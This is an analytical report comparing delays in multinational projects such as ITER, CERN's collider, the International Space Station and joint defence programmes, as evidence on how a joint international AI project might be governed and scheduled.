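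Sharing the work among several countries didn't cause these defects, so they aren't an example of what Bigot had warned about. South Korea delivered its first sector in 2020, while all five European sectors arrived between late 2024 and October 2026. The sectors on site in 2022 must therefore have been Korean, so differences between Korean and European methods can't have caused the misalignment. South Korea also supplied the thermal shields. Sharing the work may still have caused other trouble.

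The cracked pipes look like a mistake any buyer could have made, because stress corrosion takes time and a pipe could pass its factory test and leak later. The case for blaming in-kind supply is stronger with the distorted sectors, because an inspector can measure a steel edge before it leaves the factory. A paying customer can withhold payment until the part is right, whereas the ITER Organization could only refuse the part and then argue with a member government about the schedule. However, part of the distortion came from welding on site, which no factory inspection would have found.

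The repairs may also have delayed the reactor by less than three years, because the European sectors were late as well. The last of them reached the site in October 2026, sixteen years after manufacturing began. Even if every Korean part had been perfect, the ring would have had gaps until then. The repairs may still have contributed to this delay, since Fusion for Energy, the European agency, might have pushed its suppliers harder if the rest of the vessel had been ready. But the European delay arose between an agency and the companies it was paying, a client and supplier relationship that ITER as a whole lacks.

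Having two manufacturers also helped. South Korea could take over some of the work when Europe fell behind, and Fusion for Energy's director said the European companies had built on what the Koreans learned. A single manufacturer would have avoided some duplication but left the project without a backup.

### How CERN buys

CERN's member states pay according to their national income, but paying doesn't give a state the right to make any particular magnet. CERN's engineers write the specification, then CERN invites bids from companies in the member states and signs a contract with the winner. If the engineers want a change, they negotiate it with the company and pay for it from the same budget.

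National interests still play a part at CERN, which tracks how much work each country's companies have won. If a country has done badly, its bidder may get a chance to match the lowest price. This affects who gets a contract, but it doesn't give the country's government a say in small design changes.

Three companies, in France, Germany and Italy, made the Large Hadron Collider's 1,232 main bending magnets. CERN bought the superconducting cable, supplied it to all three and tested every finished magnet at its operating temperature before installing it. The work was split between countries, as with ITER's vessel, but one organisation controlled the design and the money. Making the same thing in several places seems to be a problem mainly when no single organisation has that control.

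CERN received bad components even though it paid cash for them. In 2004, engineers found defects in the line that carries cold helium around the collider's tunnel, after a contractor had begun installing it. CERN stopped the installation, took on a large part of the repair itself and rearranged the rest of the schedule around it, but the collider still lost months. Like the fault in ITER's shields, this one affected the cooling system and came to light after installation had started, but CERN didn't have to ask a government for permission to take over the job.

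If governments fix the total budget in advance and the work proves more expensive, a cash-funded project can also be late simply because it has to wait for next year's money. When CERN's Council agreed in 1996 to build the collider in one stage, it also cut the members' contributions. A large cost overrun came to light in 2001, and the members weren't willing to pay much more, so CERN had to borrow, cut back other research and spread its spending over more years. At ITER, a member usually has to cover the extra cost of its own components. This makes members reluctant to accept changes, but it also means that one central account doesn't have to absorb every overrun.

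### The magnet that failed in 2007

The United States, Japan, Russia, India and Canada weren't CERN member states, but they supplied some of the equipment for its collider in kind. Japan also gave money. American and Japanese laboratories made the magnets that squeeze the beams just before they collide. Fermilab, a US national laboratory near Chicago, mounted the magnets in their cooling vessels.

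In March 2007 one of these magnet assemblies failed a pressure test in CERN's tunnel when the supports holding the magnet inside its vessel broke. Fermilab's engineers had left a lengthwise force out of their calculations, and four design reviews had missed the error. All the assemblies of the same design needed stronger supports.

Critics of in-kind supply worry about failures like this one, in which a part came from a laboratory that CERN didn't control and its defect appeared only during assembly. But engineers from Fermilab and CERN agreed within weeks on a way to brace the magnets, and they finished the repairs that year, mostly without removing the magnets from the tunnel. CERN cancelled a short low-energy run planned for the end of 2007, but it blamed an accumulation of small delays elsewhere as well as the magnets.

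So an in-kind component that failed late delayed CERN by months, while the failures at ITER caused years of delay. CERN's budget does not explain the whole difference, because adding a brace to a magnet is much easier than reshaping the edges of a 440-tonne steel sector. But CERN also had a large staff who had built accelerators before, and in-kind components made up only a small part of the machine, so most of the other work could continue if one supplier got into trouble.

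### Two projects in between

The European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, and the European Spallation Source, a neutron laboratory in Sweden, both took contributions in cash and in kind. In each case, several European countries funded a long particle accelerator with superconducting parts, so the two projects are more alike than ITER and CERN are.

Partners supplied nearly half of the XFEL's construction value in kind. Its accelerator modules came from the kind of international supply chain that caused so much trouble at ITER. Companies in Germany and Italy made the superconducting cavities, a Polish team tested them in Hamburg, and French engineers assembled them into modules near Paris. The laser opened to users in 2017, later than its partners had first planned, but the accelerator reached its design energy the following year.

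At the Spallation Source the in-kind share was lower, at a little over a third, but the delay was longer. The laboratory was supposed to produce its first neutrons in 2019 and missed that date by years. Its managers rebaselined the project in 2021, partly because of the pandemic.

If in-kind supply were the main cause of delay, we would expect the XFEL to have done worse. It likely did better partly because DESY, an established German accelerator laboratory, coordinated the work on the accelerator. DESY had spent many years developing the technology and already ran a smaller laser based on it. The Spallation Source and ITER were both new organisations building on empty sites. Two cases are too few to be conclusive, and the pandemic disrupted construction only at the Spallation Source, because the XFEL was already finished. Still, the comparison suggests that the central team's experience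 and authority matter at least as much as the share of the project that members deliver in kind.

Bigot said that CERN's members were all European, culturally similar and used to the same standards, whereas ITER had to find standards that suppliers in South Korea, India and China could all meet. If he was right, ITER would have been slower than CERN even with a single budget.

### What the members get in return

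Governments chose in-kind supply because they wanted their own companies to learn how to build fusion reactors. ITER quotes a South Korean deputy science minister, Sung Soo Kim, who says his country has gained advanced manufacturing skills and the basis of a future fusion industry. Bigot accepted in 2015 that spreading the work had created jobs and trained specialists, but he thought the disadvantages had come to outweigh the benefits. Bigot is the better witness here, because an official celebrating his country's contribution is unlikely to point out its drawbacks. However, Bigot also had a reason to emphasise the faults of a system he was trying to change.

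Legislatures may also find it easier to vote for components built in factories at home than for cash paid to an organisation abroad. But domestic spending didn't prevent opposition to ITER in the US Senate. In 2014 a subcommittee tried to order American withdrawal, and the following year Senator Dianne Feinstein complained of the $1.2 billion already spent on a project "in another country that we may never see benefits from". Much of that money had gone to American companies and laboratories. Congress dropped the withdrawal order and kept paying, so the domestic work may have helped, but it clearly hadn't convinced Feinstein, one of the two senators who were to write the next funding bill.

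Russia's position gives the argument more support. Since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Union has shut Russia out of much of its research funding, but Russia remains a full member of ITER with a 9.1% share. It has made one of the ring-shaped magnets that control the plasma and supplies gyrotrons, which heat the plasma with high-frequency waves. Digi24's *Moscova rămâne în proiectul ITER, în ciuda sancțiunilor europene*, drawing on Euronews' *The Russian exception* (2026), adds that Russia also supplies equipment that protects the magnets' power supply. Realtid's *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare* reports that ITER signed a cooperation agreement with Russia's Kurchatov Institute in June 2026 and that the Russian science minister visited the site in July.

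Part of the explanation is that ITER's rules let members leave but don't let the others expel them. In-kind supply also makes a member hard to replace. If a member that paid 9.1% of the costs in cash left, the others could make up the loss by each paying 10% more. But if the same member was halfway through making a magnet, somebody else would have to learn how to make it, possibly in a new factory. That gives the other members a strong reason to keep a difficult partner, and gives the partner a good deal of influence over them.

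Whether this is a benefit depends on what one thinks of the partner. Olena Lapenko of DiXi Group, a Ukrainian think tank, argues in an article summarised by European Pravda's *Почему РФ сохраняет сотрудничество с европейцами в ядерной сфере* (2026) that ITER has become an exception to sanctions that works in Russia's favour and gives it access to technology with possible military uses. She notes that CERN froze its cooperation with Russian state institutions, and concludes that ITER lacks political will more than legal means. The comparison is not quite fair, because Russia was only an observer at CERN and CERN needed much less from it. Even so, the difference supports her wider point that relying on a government for components makes it harder to break with that government later. This would be a serious drawback in a joint AI project, where members might worry about each other stealing the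 technology.

### Why ITER has recently gone faster

Since 2023 ITER has repaired the defective components and begun to run ahead of its new baseline, although its members still contribute mostly in kind. This may suggest that in-kind supply was not the main cause of the delays.

Most of the visible improvement, however, has been in assembly. Sergio Orlandi, the head of the construction project, promised a module in the pit "every two to three months" (ITER's *Sector module #7 finalized*). Crews have come close to that pace, with seven installed between April 2025 and the end of November 2026, an average of one about every three and a quarter months, and the second finished about six weeks early, according to ITER (2025). The leader of the module assembly team credited a learning curve that had come sooner than expected (ITER's *Sector module lift*).

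A Chinese-led group of companies does this work under a contract with the ITER Organization. The central team chose the contractor, pays it and can ask it to change its methods without consulting seven governments. ITER therefore runs the fastest part of the project much as CERN would, so the improvement isn't good evidence that in-kind supply is harmless.

ITER reports that the French nuclear regulator has agreed to exempt the vacuum vessel from the general rules for pressure equipment, which should save time and money. By October 2026, all the large components of the reactor's core, which were the hardest parts to manufacture, were also on site. Most delays from in-kind supply occur earlier, while components are being designed and made.

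In-kind deliveries have improved too. In November 2025 ITER said that several key components had arrived on schedule, which suggests that the system can work. But that schedule was the 2024 plan, which already allowed for late parts. The chair of the Council wrote in the annual report for 2023 that this plan "critically depends" on the members delivering components on time and of sufficient quality (ITER). ITER still needs equipment for the inside of the vessel and for heating the plasma, and many of these deliveries could also be late.

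The recent progress weakens the claim that a project with in-kind contributions is bound to be slow, but not the narrower claim that in-kind supply slows design changes when the central team has little money or authority of its own. A joint AI project could largely avoid that problem by collecting cash and buying its chips and data centres from one budget. If it did, we should not expect it to have the delays that ITER's procurement system caused.

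## Waiting for one partner: the assembly of the International Space Station

A joint AI project that bought its chips and data centres with a shared budget could still depend on a single member for something nobody else could supply quickly, such as the machines that make the most advanced chips. Dependence on one partner delayed the International Space Station twice. In the late 1990s the partners waited more than two years for a Russian module, and after 2003 they waited more than three years for American spacecraft to resume assembly.

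### Why nobody could move in without Zvezda

The Russian module was Zvezda, also known as the Service Module. According to NASA's *Space Station 20th*, it contained sleeping compartments, a galley, a toilet, and equipment that removed carbon dioxide from the air and generated oxygen. It also had engines to raise the station's orbit from time to time, because the trace of atmosphere at that height slows the station and makes it sink.

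Two modules were already in orbit when Zvezda launched. Zarya, which Russia built with American money, steered the station at first, and Unity was an American connecting piece. Neither could support a permanent crew, and the United States didn't plan to add its own life-support equipment until later, so the first permanent crew had to wait for Zvezda.

Zvezda's delay was also holding up much of the later assembly. Furniss, in *Zvezda has finally docked to the International Space Station*, described the building where NASA stored and prepared station parts as "bursting at the seams", because shuttle flights couldn't deliver them until Zvezda was in place. But not all the American hardware was ready. The American laboratory, Destiny, was still being tested for leaks in July 2000, the month Zvezda launched. If Zvezda had flown on time, some of the later assembly would probably have had to wait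 for American parts instead.

### How Zvezda came to be 27 months late

Zvezda was due to launch in April 1998, according to Flight International. GAO's *Space Station* (1997) reports that in late 1995 NASA began to doubt whether Russia could pay for the module. The Russian government repeatedly said it would solve the problem, "despite mounting evidence to the contrary", and gave formal notice of a delay only in the autumn of 1996. In May 1997 NASA issued a new assembly schedule, which allowed for an eight-month delay to Zvezda.

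NASA's first doubts had come about a year and a half earlier. An earlier admission from Russia would have given NASA more time to prepare a substitute, though it wouldn't have produced the money.

GAO reported that NASA officials still believed in November 1997 that Zvezda could launch in December 1998. By August 1999 the planned date was November 1999, according to GAO's *Space Station* (1999). By then NASA had started paying for some of the Russian work. In 1998 it gave the Russian Space Agency $60 million towards Zvezda and towards Soyuz and Progress, Russia's crew and cargo spacecraft. In return it received 4,000 hours of crew time and some storage space on the station. It planned to provide another $100 million in 1999 in exchange for goods and services.

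Zvezda was to launch on a Proton rocket, but Protons crashed on 5 July and 27 October 1999. Harwood (2000), in *Proton rocket to lift Zvezda*, reports that investigators blamed debris that workers had left in the second-stage engines more than six years earlier. Russian officials wanted two successful flights with improved engines before they risked Zvezda. The second such flight was on 5 July 2000, and Zvezda launched a week later. The first permanent crew moved into the station that November.

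Zvezda was 27 months late. If we attribute the delay up to November 1999 to funding and the rest to the rocket, funding accounts for 19 months and the rocket for eight. This split is approximate, because the first Proton had already crashed when GAO gave the November date, so that date may have included some allowance for the crash. If we count from the crash instead, the rocket could account for about a year at most.

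Engineers also spent some of those last months finishing the module. They were still working on its software in the spring of 2000, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *The Zvezda module reaches launch pad*. But in February a NASA spokesman had called the module "essentially ready" and said the launch date depended on the Proton.

The rocket failures had little to do with multinational governance, since a purely Russian station would also have had to wait for the Proton. The shortage of money was also a Russian problem, but it held up the other partners because each one paid for its own modules.

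Russia built Zarya as well as Zvezda, but it built Zarya under a contract funded by the United States, and that module reached orbit in November 1998. Zarya would probably have launched sooner if NASA hadn't held back the early launches to wait for Zvezda. Zvezda was more complicated, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that Russian factories could deliver when they were paid.

### Whether Russia made the station later

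The delay to Zvezda doesn't mean that the station would have been finished sooner without Russia. When Russia joined in 1993, NASA expected its participation to bring the end of assembly forward by 15 months, from about September 2003 to June 2002. By May 1998 the expected date had slipped to December 2003, partly because of Zvezda and partly, GAO said, because of the American prime contractor, Boeing. That was 18 months later than the plan with Russia, but only about three months later than the date expected without it.

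The plan without Russia would probably have slipped as well, so even in 1998 Russia may have been saving time. Without Russia, there might also have been no station. In an interview for *Stakes sky high for this week's Zvezda launch* (Harwood, 2000), the space policy analyst John Pike described a political consensus that "it was only the cooperation with the Russians that saved it" in Congress. A joint AI project could likewise miss its dates because of one member and still finish earlier than it would have without that member.

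### What the partners did with the time

NASA set aside $15 million to use part of the delay to test early station hardware together on the ground, where engineers can easily reach any faults they find. Harwood (2000), in *A rocky road to launch*, reports that NASA flight director Mark Ferring said the American and Russian control teams had also learned from each other. Ferring was speaking days before the launch and had good reason to present the delay favorably.

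The wait also caused some damage. Several of Zarya's systems were deteriorating in orbit, and NASA had to add a shuttle flight in 2000. The shuttle's crew replaced four of the module's six batteries.

The delay did not bring Zvezda up to the station's safety requirements. In August 1999, when the module was already more than a year late, GAO reported that it didn't meet the requirement for protection against orbital debris. Its windows had two layers, while the American design had four. NASA intended to waive the requirement and have the missing shields added in orbit about three and a half years after launch. It estimated the chance of debris penetrating the module before then at less than 10%, and judged that acceptable because the station needed what Zvezda would provide.

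### The arithmetic of dependence

Suppose a project needs a part from each of five partners before work can continue, and each partner has a 0.9 probability of being on time, independently of the others. The probability that all five are on time is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the project has about a two in five chance of being held up even though each partner is fairly reliable. For the project to have a 0.9 probability of staying on time, each partner would need a probability of about 0.98.

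To estimate the length of a delay as well as its chance, suppose that every partner is late and that each delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of six months. This distribution has many short delays and a few very long ones. The expected remaining delay does not depend on how late a partner already is, so a partner that is a year late will take another six months on average.

The project has to wait for the longest of the five delays. With n partners and a mean delay of m, the expected longest delay is

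m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

With five partners and a mean delay of six months each, the expected wait for all five parts is about 13.7 months. The first part arrives after 1.2 months on average, a fifth of six months, because any of the five partners might deliver it. With four parts outstanding, the next takes another 1.5 months on average. The last three take a further two, three and six months, so almost half of the expected wait is for the last partner alone.

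These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row changes one thing about the example and leaves the rest alone.

| Assumption | Expected delay to the project (months) |
|---|---|
| Five partners, all late, all on the critical path | 13.7 |
| Ten partners instead of five | 17.6 |
| Work can continue without one of the five parts | 12.5 |
| The project can use a substitute for any part after 12 months | 10.1 |
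| The schedule has six months of slack | 7.8 |
| All five partners are late by the same amount | 6.0 |
| Each partner is on time with probability 0.9, and late ones average six months | 2.7 |

The last row, which combines the two examples, is much lower than 13.7 months because usually at most one partner is late. The 13.7-month figure therefore describes a project in which every partner is in trouble, and is too high for partners who usually deliver on time.

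Doubling the number of partners adds only about four months. If someone invited more governments to join an AI project in order to slow it, each new member would add less delay than the one before, unless the new members also slowed the decisions.

The least realistic assumption is that the partners' delays are independent. ESA's *Europe's first Space Station hardware set for launch on board Zvezda module* (2000) records that Zvezda's central computers came from Europe. A European delay could therefore have caused a Russian one. Delays that spread this way hold the project up for longer than independent delays would. In the extreme case, where each partner can start only when the one before has finished, the five delays add up to 30 months on average. But a shared cause, such as a pandemic, can delay every partner during the same months, and those delays don't add up.

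The same arithmetic would apply to a national project with five essential contractors, and the station had contractor trouble as well. In 1997 NASA refused to pay Boeing an award fee of nearly $34 million and made it return almost $10 million already paid. Boeing's estimate of its final overrun still rose from $600 million that year to $986 million by August 1999.

### Substitutes and a different order of assembly

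If each of the five parts has a backup supplier who is also on time with probability 0.9, independently of the first, each part is on time with probability 0.99. The probability that all five parts are on time then rises from 0.59 to about 0.95.

NASA tried to arrange a backup for Zvezda. From 1997 it paid for the Interim Control Module, an unmanned propulsion unit that could keep the station in orbit for up to three years. It also had engineers modify Zarya, and it later planned a permanent American propulsion module. In 1999 it estimated that protecting the station against Russian failures would cost about $1.2 billion. The two payments to Russia, made and planned, accounted for only $160 million of this.

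The Interim Control Module would have replaced only some of what Zvezda did. In planning documents that Harwood reported on just before the launch, NASA assumed that losing Zvezda would delay the station's completion by at least three years. The substitute would have gone up around April 2001, and NASA would probably have continued with five shuttle flights, which would have delivered Destiny and the station's robot arm. But nobody could have lived on the station full-time until NASA had developed its own life-support systems.

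NASA didn't end up needing the substitutes. It stopped work on the Interim Control Module in October 2000 and cancelled the permanent one in March 2001, partly to save money, according to a status report on SpaceRef. That doesn't make them a waste, since they were insurance against the failure of one partner, but they show how expensive such insurance can be.

Changing the order of work is cheaper, but it has limits. Before the station existed, NASA could fly other shuttle missions while a delayed one waited. But station parts had to go up in a particular order, because each new section needed something to attach to. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) quotes an employee as saying that once all the constraints had taken effect, a "one-week slip has turned into a couple of months".

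### When the strongest partner stopped

A strong partner can delay a joint project more than a weak one. In 1999, when the station was waiting for Zvezda, nearly everyone would have named Russia as its weakest partner. But the longest interruption to assembly came from the United States, which led the partnership and paid for most of the work.

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven people on board. NASA grounded the remaining shuttles, which were the only vehicles that could carry the station's large sections. The next section due for launch, a part of the station's long supporting frame with solar panels attached, had been at the launch site since 2000. NASA had planned to launch it in May 2003 but did not launch it until September 2006, a delay of three years and four months, which was longer than Zvezda's.

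The station stayed occupied because Russia had its own spacecraft. Soyuz carried the crews and Progress brought supplies, though the partners reduced the crew from three people to two because they could deliver fewer supplies. Assembly stopped because Russia couldn't replace the shuttle for lifting large sections.

NASA's earlier plans for managing without Russia would have weakened this protection. The last step of its 1997 contingency plan assumed that Russia would leave and that the other partners would take over Russia's supply flights and crew rescue. NASA would have flown its share of the supply flights on the shuttle or bought them from Russia or another supplier. If NASA had relied on the shuttle for these flights, the loss of Columbia might have left the station with no way to keep a crew supplied.

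In 1999, GAO found that NASA had a plan for Russian failures but no approved plan for late or lost critical hardware in general. It recommended that NASA finish one before Zvezda flew, and later marked the recommendation as implemented. Partners who worry mostly about the least reliable member can easily overlook the risk that the member they depend on most will fail.

The delay depends on both how likely a partner is to fail and how badly the others need what it supplies, so the "weakest partner" rule is mistaken, or at least incomplete. A weak partner may delay nobody if its part is easy to replace. Even a strong partner can stop the whole project when it supplies something that no other partner has.

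### The date that NASA wouldn't move

The Board found that the station's schedule had put pressure on the shuttle programme in the months before Columbia's last mission, although that mission wasn't flying to the station. It traced much of this pressure to a single date, 19 February 2004, when a shuttle was due to deliver Node 2. This connecting module would complete the core of the American part of the station, and the partners would later attach the European and Japanese laboratories to it.

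NASA set the Node 2 date in 2001, while planning to save money by limiting the shuttle to four station flights a year. The Board thought the date had initially been realistic. But the station was already late and over budget, and NASA needed to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep to a schedule, so when earlier flights slipped, managers kept the Node 2 date and scheduled the flights before it closer together. By the late summer of 2002, they had to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months.

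A partner's delays added to the schedule pressure. The Italian company Alenia was building Node 2, and by December 2002 its delivery had slipped by about six months in three stages. NASA kept the launch date unchanged by cutting some of the testing at Kennedy Space Center, doing more jobs in parallel and adding shifts.

NASA headquarters also sent managers a screensaver that counted down to 19 February 2004. In December 2002 the managers thought the most probable launch date was between 19 March and 19 April, but the official target stayed the same.

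When the shuttle Atlantis launched in October 2002, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit one of the boosters. NASA had classified every earlier foam loss it knew of from that part of the tank as an anomaly, which had to be resolved or proved harmless before the next flight. This time managers instead ordered a study due after the next launch, and the deadline later slipped until after Columbia's flight. In January 2003, foam from the same part of the tank hit Columbia's left wing during launch, and the damage caused the shuttle to break up during re-entry.

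If managers had delayed the flight after Atlantis's beyond early December to deal with the foam, the station's crew would have exceeded their 180-day limit in orbit and NASA would have missed the Node 2 date. The Board concluded that NASA's commitment to the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled both foam strikes. Senior NASA managers denied there had been undue pressure, but staff in both the shuttle and station programmes disagreed, and the Board thought the evidence favoured the staff.

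The Board was right to be cautious about how much the date explained. NASA had been getting used to foam strikes for twenty years, and in 1992, long before the Node 2 date was set, it had launched a shuttle before resolving a foam problem from the previous flight. A relaxed schedule might not have changed the managers' minds. However, some evidence from the flight itself suggests that the schedule mattered. While Columbia was in orbit, Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked about the foam mostly because of what it might mean for the next shuttle flight. Her questions at the time are more persuasive evidence than what people remembered after the accident.

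The pressure arose partly because NASA had already missed so many dates for the station that it was very reluctant to miss another. The delays therefore left the people doing the safety work with less time. The same could happen in a joint AI project. After several missed dates, its governments might insist on meeting the next one, and the final safety tests would be among the easiest things to shorten. Alignment researchers might then have too little time to test the finished system, despite years of delay.

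NASA had been struggling to avoid a delay of a month or two in launching Node 2. The module launched in October 2007, three years and eight months late.

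## Multinational governance or technical novelty: separating the causes

The International Space Station had to wait for Russia's Zvezda module and later for the shuttle, but a purely American station would have had to wait for the shuttle too. To tell how much of the delay the partnership caused, we would need to know how late the same station would have been under one government.

Suppose several governments together finish a machine on date A, and one government working alone would have finished it on date N. The delay due to multinational governance is then A − N. Nobody can observe N, because the machine is built only once. The gap between the planned date and A is a poor substitute, because one government alone would probably have missed the planned date too.

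For some projects, there may be no single-country schedule to compare with the multinational one. None of ITER's members has offered to build the reactor alone, so without the partnership it might not be built at all. AI is different, because companies are already building the most capable systems without a joint project.

### Why late multinational projects prove little

Governments tend to share a project when it is too expensive or too difficult for one of them. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Impediments to Interagency Collaboration on Space and Earth Science Missions* (2011) found that the missions agencies consider sharing are often "intrinsically complex", even before collaboration adds any complexity. Multinational projects could therefore be late because they were harder to begin with, just as a specialist hospital may lose more of its patients than a village clinic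 because it takes the sickest ones.

Partners can also make the machine harder to build. Suppose a family could build a garden shed in four weekends. Their neighbours offer to share it, but they want a workbench and a wider door, and one family would need six weekends to build that larger shed. The two families build it together, argue about the paint, and take seven weekends. Sharing added three weekends, two because of the larger design and one because of the argument.

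In general, if N′ is the date on which one government would have finished the larger, shared design, then

A − N = (A − N′) + (N′ − N)

Morgan Dwyer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues studied American weather satellites that several agencies built together. They write in *Examining Increased Costs Associated With Joint Government Programs*, published in Science Trends, that costs rise when engineers design a joint system to meet all the agencies' combined requirements.

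It is hard to adjust a comparison for novelty because the partners in a multinational project can themselves make the design more ambitious. Researchers who compare only machines of equal difficulty will miss the time this added. Researchers who make no adjustment will blame governance for delays that would have happened under any governance.

Comparisons of finished projects can also mislead because national projects are easier to cancel. The Superconducting Super Collider was an American accelerator under construction in Texas, with a planned ring 87 kilometres around. By 1993 its estimated cost had more than doubled, and the Clinton administration had proposed adding about three years to the schedule. Congress cancelled it that October, after spending about $2 billion. If Congress had let it continue, it would probably now be a famous example of a late national project, but comparisons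 of finished projects leave it out because it was never completed.

In June 1993 the House of Representatives preserved the space station by a single vote, and the next day it voted 280 to 150 to end funding for the collider. The station already had foreign partners, while the collider had attracted very little foreign money. The National Research Council's *NASA Interagency Collaboration* (2011) cites the station as a case in which partners protected a programme from drastic changes in budgets and politics. The two votes are only weak evidence of this protection, because the projects also differed in cost, purpose and contractors.

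Cancellation can distort the comparison between national and multinational projects. Suppose there are ten of each, and in each group five would finish two years late and five would finish eight years late, so the average delay is five years. If governments cancel three of the worst national projects and none of the multinational ones, the average delay for the remaining national projects falls to 3.7 years. The multinational projects then look 1.3 years slower, although governance hasn't delayed any of them.

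### Five research machines

Comparing a few similar machines can rule out some simple explanations, though it can't remove these biases. The dates below mark the end of construction at the National Ignition Facility, the first neutrons at the Spallation Neutron Source, and the first plasma at the other three. They are rounded, and the planned dates for Wendelstein 7-X and JT-60SA are approximate because both projects revised their early schedules.

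| Project | Governance | Start | Planned | Actual | Slip as a share of planned duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility | National (US) | 1997 | 2002 | 2009 | Over 100% |
| Wendelstein 7-X | Mainly national (Germany) | 1996 | 2006 | 2015 | About 90% |
| Spallation Neutron Source | National (US) | 1999 | 2006 | 2006 | About 0% |
| Joint European Torus | Multinational | 1978 | 1983 | 1983 | About 0% |
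| JT-60SA | Multinational (EU and Japan) | 2007 | 2016 | 2023 | About 80% |

The National Ignition Facility, in California, fires 192 laser beams at a small target containing fusion fuel. The US government alone paid for it, and one of its laboratories ran the project. GAO blamed the delay in building it largely on poor management and oversight, and the laboratory had also underestimated how hard it would be to assemble the lasers in clean conditions. The facility's scientists had hoped to achieve ignition, a fusion reaction that releases more energy than the lasers deliver to the target, by 2012, but they did not achieve it until December 2022.

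Wendelstein 7-X is a fusion machine in northern Germany. European funds paid part of the cost, but a German institute ran the project. Manufacturers struggled with its 70 superconducting magnets, 50 of which have irregular, twisted shapes.

A novel machine can therefore overrun by roughly its whole planned duration with one government in charge. On the same measure, ITER has slipped by about 70% since its 2010 plan, and the Large Hadron Collider slipped by between about 35% and 55%. Anyone who blames ITER's lateness mainly on its seven members has to explain why the two national machines overran by a larger share. Those machines might still have been later with seven members, and a short planned duration, like the one in California, makes a large percentage easier to reach.

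The Joint European Torus (JET) is the best evidence that a multinational project can finish on time. Several European governments built it at Culham in England, reportedly on schedule and close to budget. Its American counterpart, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, produced its first plasma in December 1982, only six months before JET did.

But JET's record leaves out its clearest delay. Its designers had a proposal ready in 1975, but the governments argued for about two years over which country would host the machine before settling on Culham in October 1977. The construction schedule began after that, so the argument doesn't count as slippage, though the machine may well have been finished two years later than it would have been under a single government.

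JET also had advantages that many joint projects lack. Its members paid mostly in cash to one team under one director, much as CERN's members do. It was far larger than earlier machines of its kind, but its magnets were ordinary copper coils, which are much easier to make than superconducting ones. We can conclude from JET that multinational governance doesn't always make a project miss its dates, but not that JET's members would have built ITER on time.

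JT-60SA, a fusion machine in Japan with superconducting magnets, was a joint project of the European Union and Japan, which each supplied components in kind. It was late and JET was not, which could be because JT-60SA's magnets were harder to build or because its procurement system was more awkward. The comparison can't separate these two explanations.

JT-60SA and Wendelstein 7-X are useful to compare because both were European-funded fusion machines with superconducting magnets. JT-60SA, the joint project, overran its schedule by a slightly smaller percentage than Wendelstein 7-X, which was mainly German. This suggests that superconducting magnets contribute more to delay than the number of governments does, but Wendelstein 7-X's magnets were much more unusual. If JT-60SA was easier to build and still overran by 80%, multinational governance could have added a good deal to its delay.

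Multinational governance probably didn't cause all of JT-60SA's delay. In March 2021, when assembly was complete, an electrical fault damaged one of the machine's magnet connections during testing. The insulation at the connection was too weak, a mistake that a national project could equally have made. The machine made its first plasma in October 2023, more than two and a half years after the fault.

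The Spallation Neutron Source in Tennessee is the strongest evidence that multinational governance causes delays. Six American national laboratories built it for one government and finished within the schedule and budget set early in construction. The multinational European Spallation Source, which does the same job in much the same way, is years late. The American machine was also among the first to use superconducting cavities to accelerate protons for this purpose, so the Europeans had an example to learn from.

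Of all the pairs here, this one gives the best reason to think that governance can delay a project by years. Governance isn't the only possible explanation, though, because the European source is meant to be more powerful and was also hampered by the pandemic and by having a new organisation.

### How late ordinary large projects are

Most large projects are late, including those involving only one government and familiar technology. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar who collects data on big projects, found that only 8.5% of more than 16,000 projects kept to both their budgets and their schedules, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. He and his colleagues found that eight in ten of 245 large dams were late, and that construction took 44% longer than planned on average.

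The average dam's 44% schedule overrun is a useful starting point because a dam is easier to build than a fusion reactor. If ITER had overrun its 2010 plan by the same percentage, it would have been a little over seven years late instead of twelve. The remaining five years or so have to reflect both the added difficulty of building a fusion reactor and the effects of having seven members.

These base rates make it implausible that one government would have finished ITER on time, but they don't firmly limit how much of the delay multinational governance could have caused. ITER might have avoided some of the ordinary causes of delay and had more trouble with its members instead. A twelve-year slip could also be ordinary bad luck, since some dams ran far later than the average.

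### What British defence programmes add

Defence ministries buy equipment jointly often enough to provide more than a few cases. The National Audit Office's *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001) is one of the few studies that quantify the delay caused by partners. The office, which audits British public spending, ran a census of the defence programmes that Britain shared with other governments under formal agreements. It found 64, with 19 partner nations, and sent a questionnaire to each programme's manager.

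On costs, the office found five programmes for which the ministry had also estimated the price of a national alternative. The total cost of developing the equipment jointly was higher in all five:

| Programme | Partners | Joint development cost as a share of the national estimate |
|---|---|---|
| TRACER armoured vehicle | 2 | 141% |
| Merlin helicopter | 2 | 143% |
| Tornado aircraft | 3 | 161% |
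| Common New Generation Frigate | 3 | 179% |
| Eurofighter aircraft | 4 | 196% |

These figures are close to the square root of the number of partners, which would give 141% for two, 173% for three and 200% for four. If n partners split such a cost equally, each pays 1/√n of what the project would cost one country alone. With four partners, the total cost doubles but each partner pays half of what it would pay alone, so a finance minister might like a joint programme even if it is inefficient.

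All five percentages compare estimates that officials made before development, not final costs. The office acknowledged that nobody could check the estimates for options the ministry had rejected. With only five cases, the fit to the square root could also be a coincidence.

The office found that partners seemed to matter much less to cost overruns than to delays. Joint development programmes had gone over their estimates by a net £1.3 billion, and managers attributed £145 million of this to co-operation. The office gave that share as 2%, and Flight International repeated the figure, but £145 million is 11% of £1.3 billion. The £145 million is more likely to be right than the 2%, because 2% would be only £26 million, and the report attributes £100 million to a single cause, the change in Eurofighter's requirements after Germany became worried about its cost.

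Even 11% is a small share, but partners may still have added substantially to costs, because the ministry had already included much of the extra expense in its original estimates. An overrun counts only spending above the estimate, so it excludes costs that planners expected. Delay figures can likewise exclude some of the time partners add, if planners expect them to be slow and set a later date.

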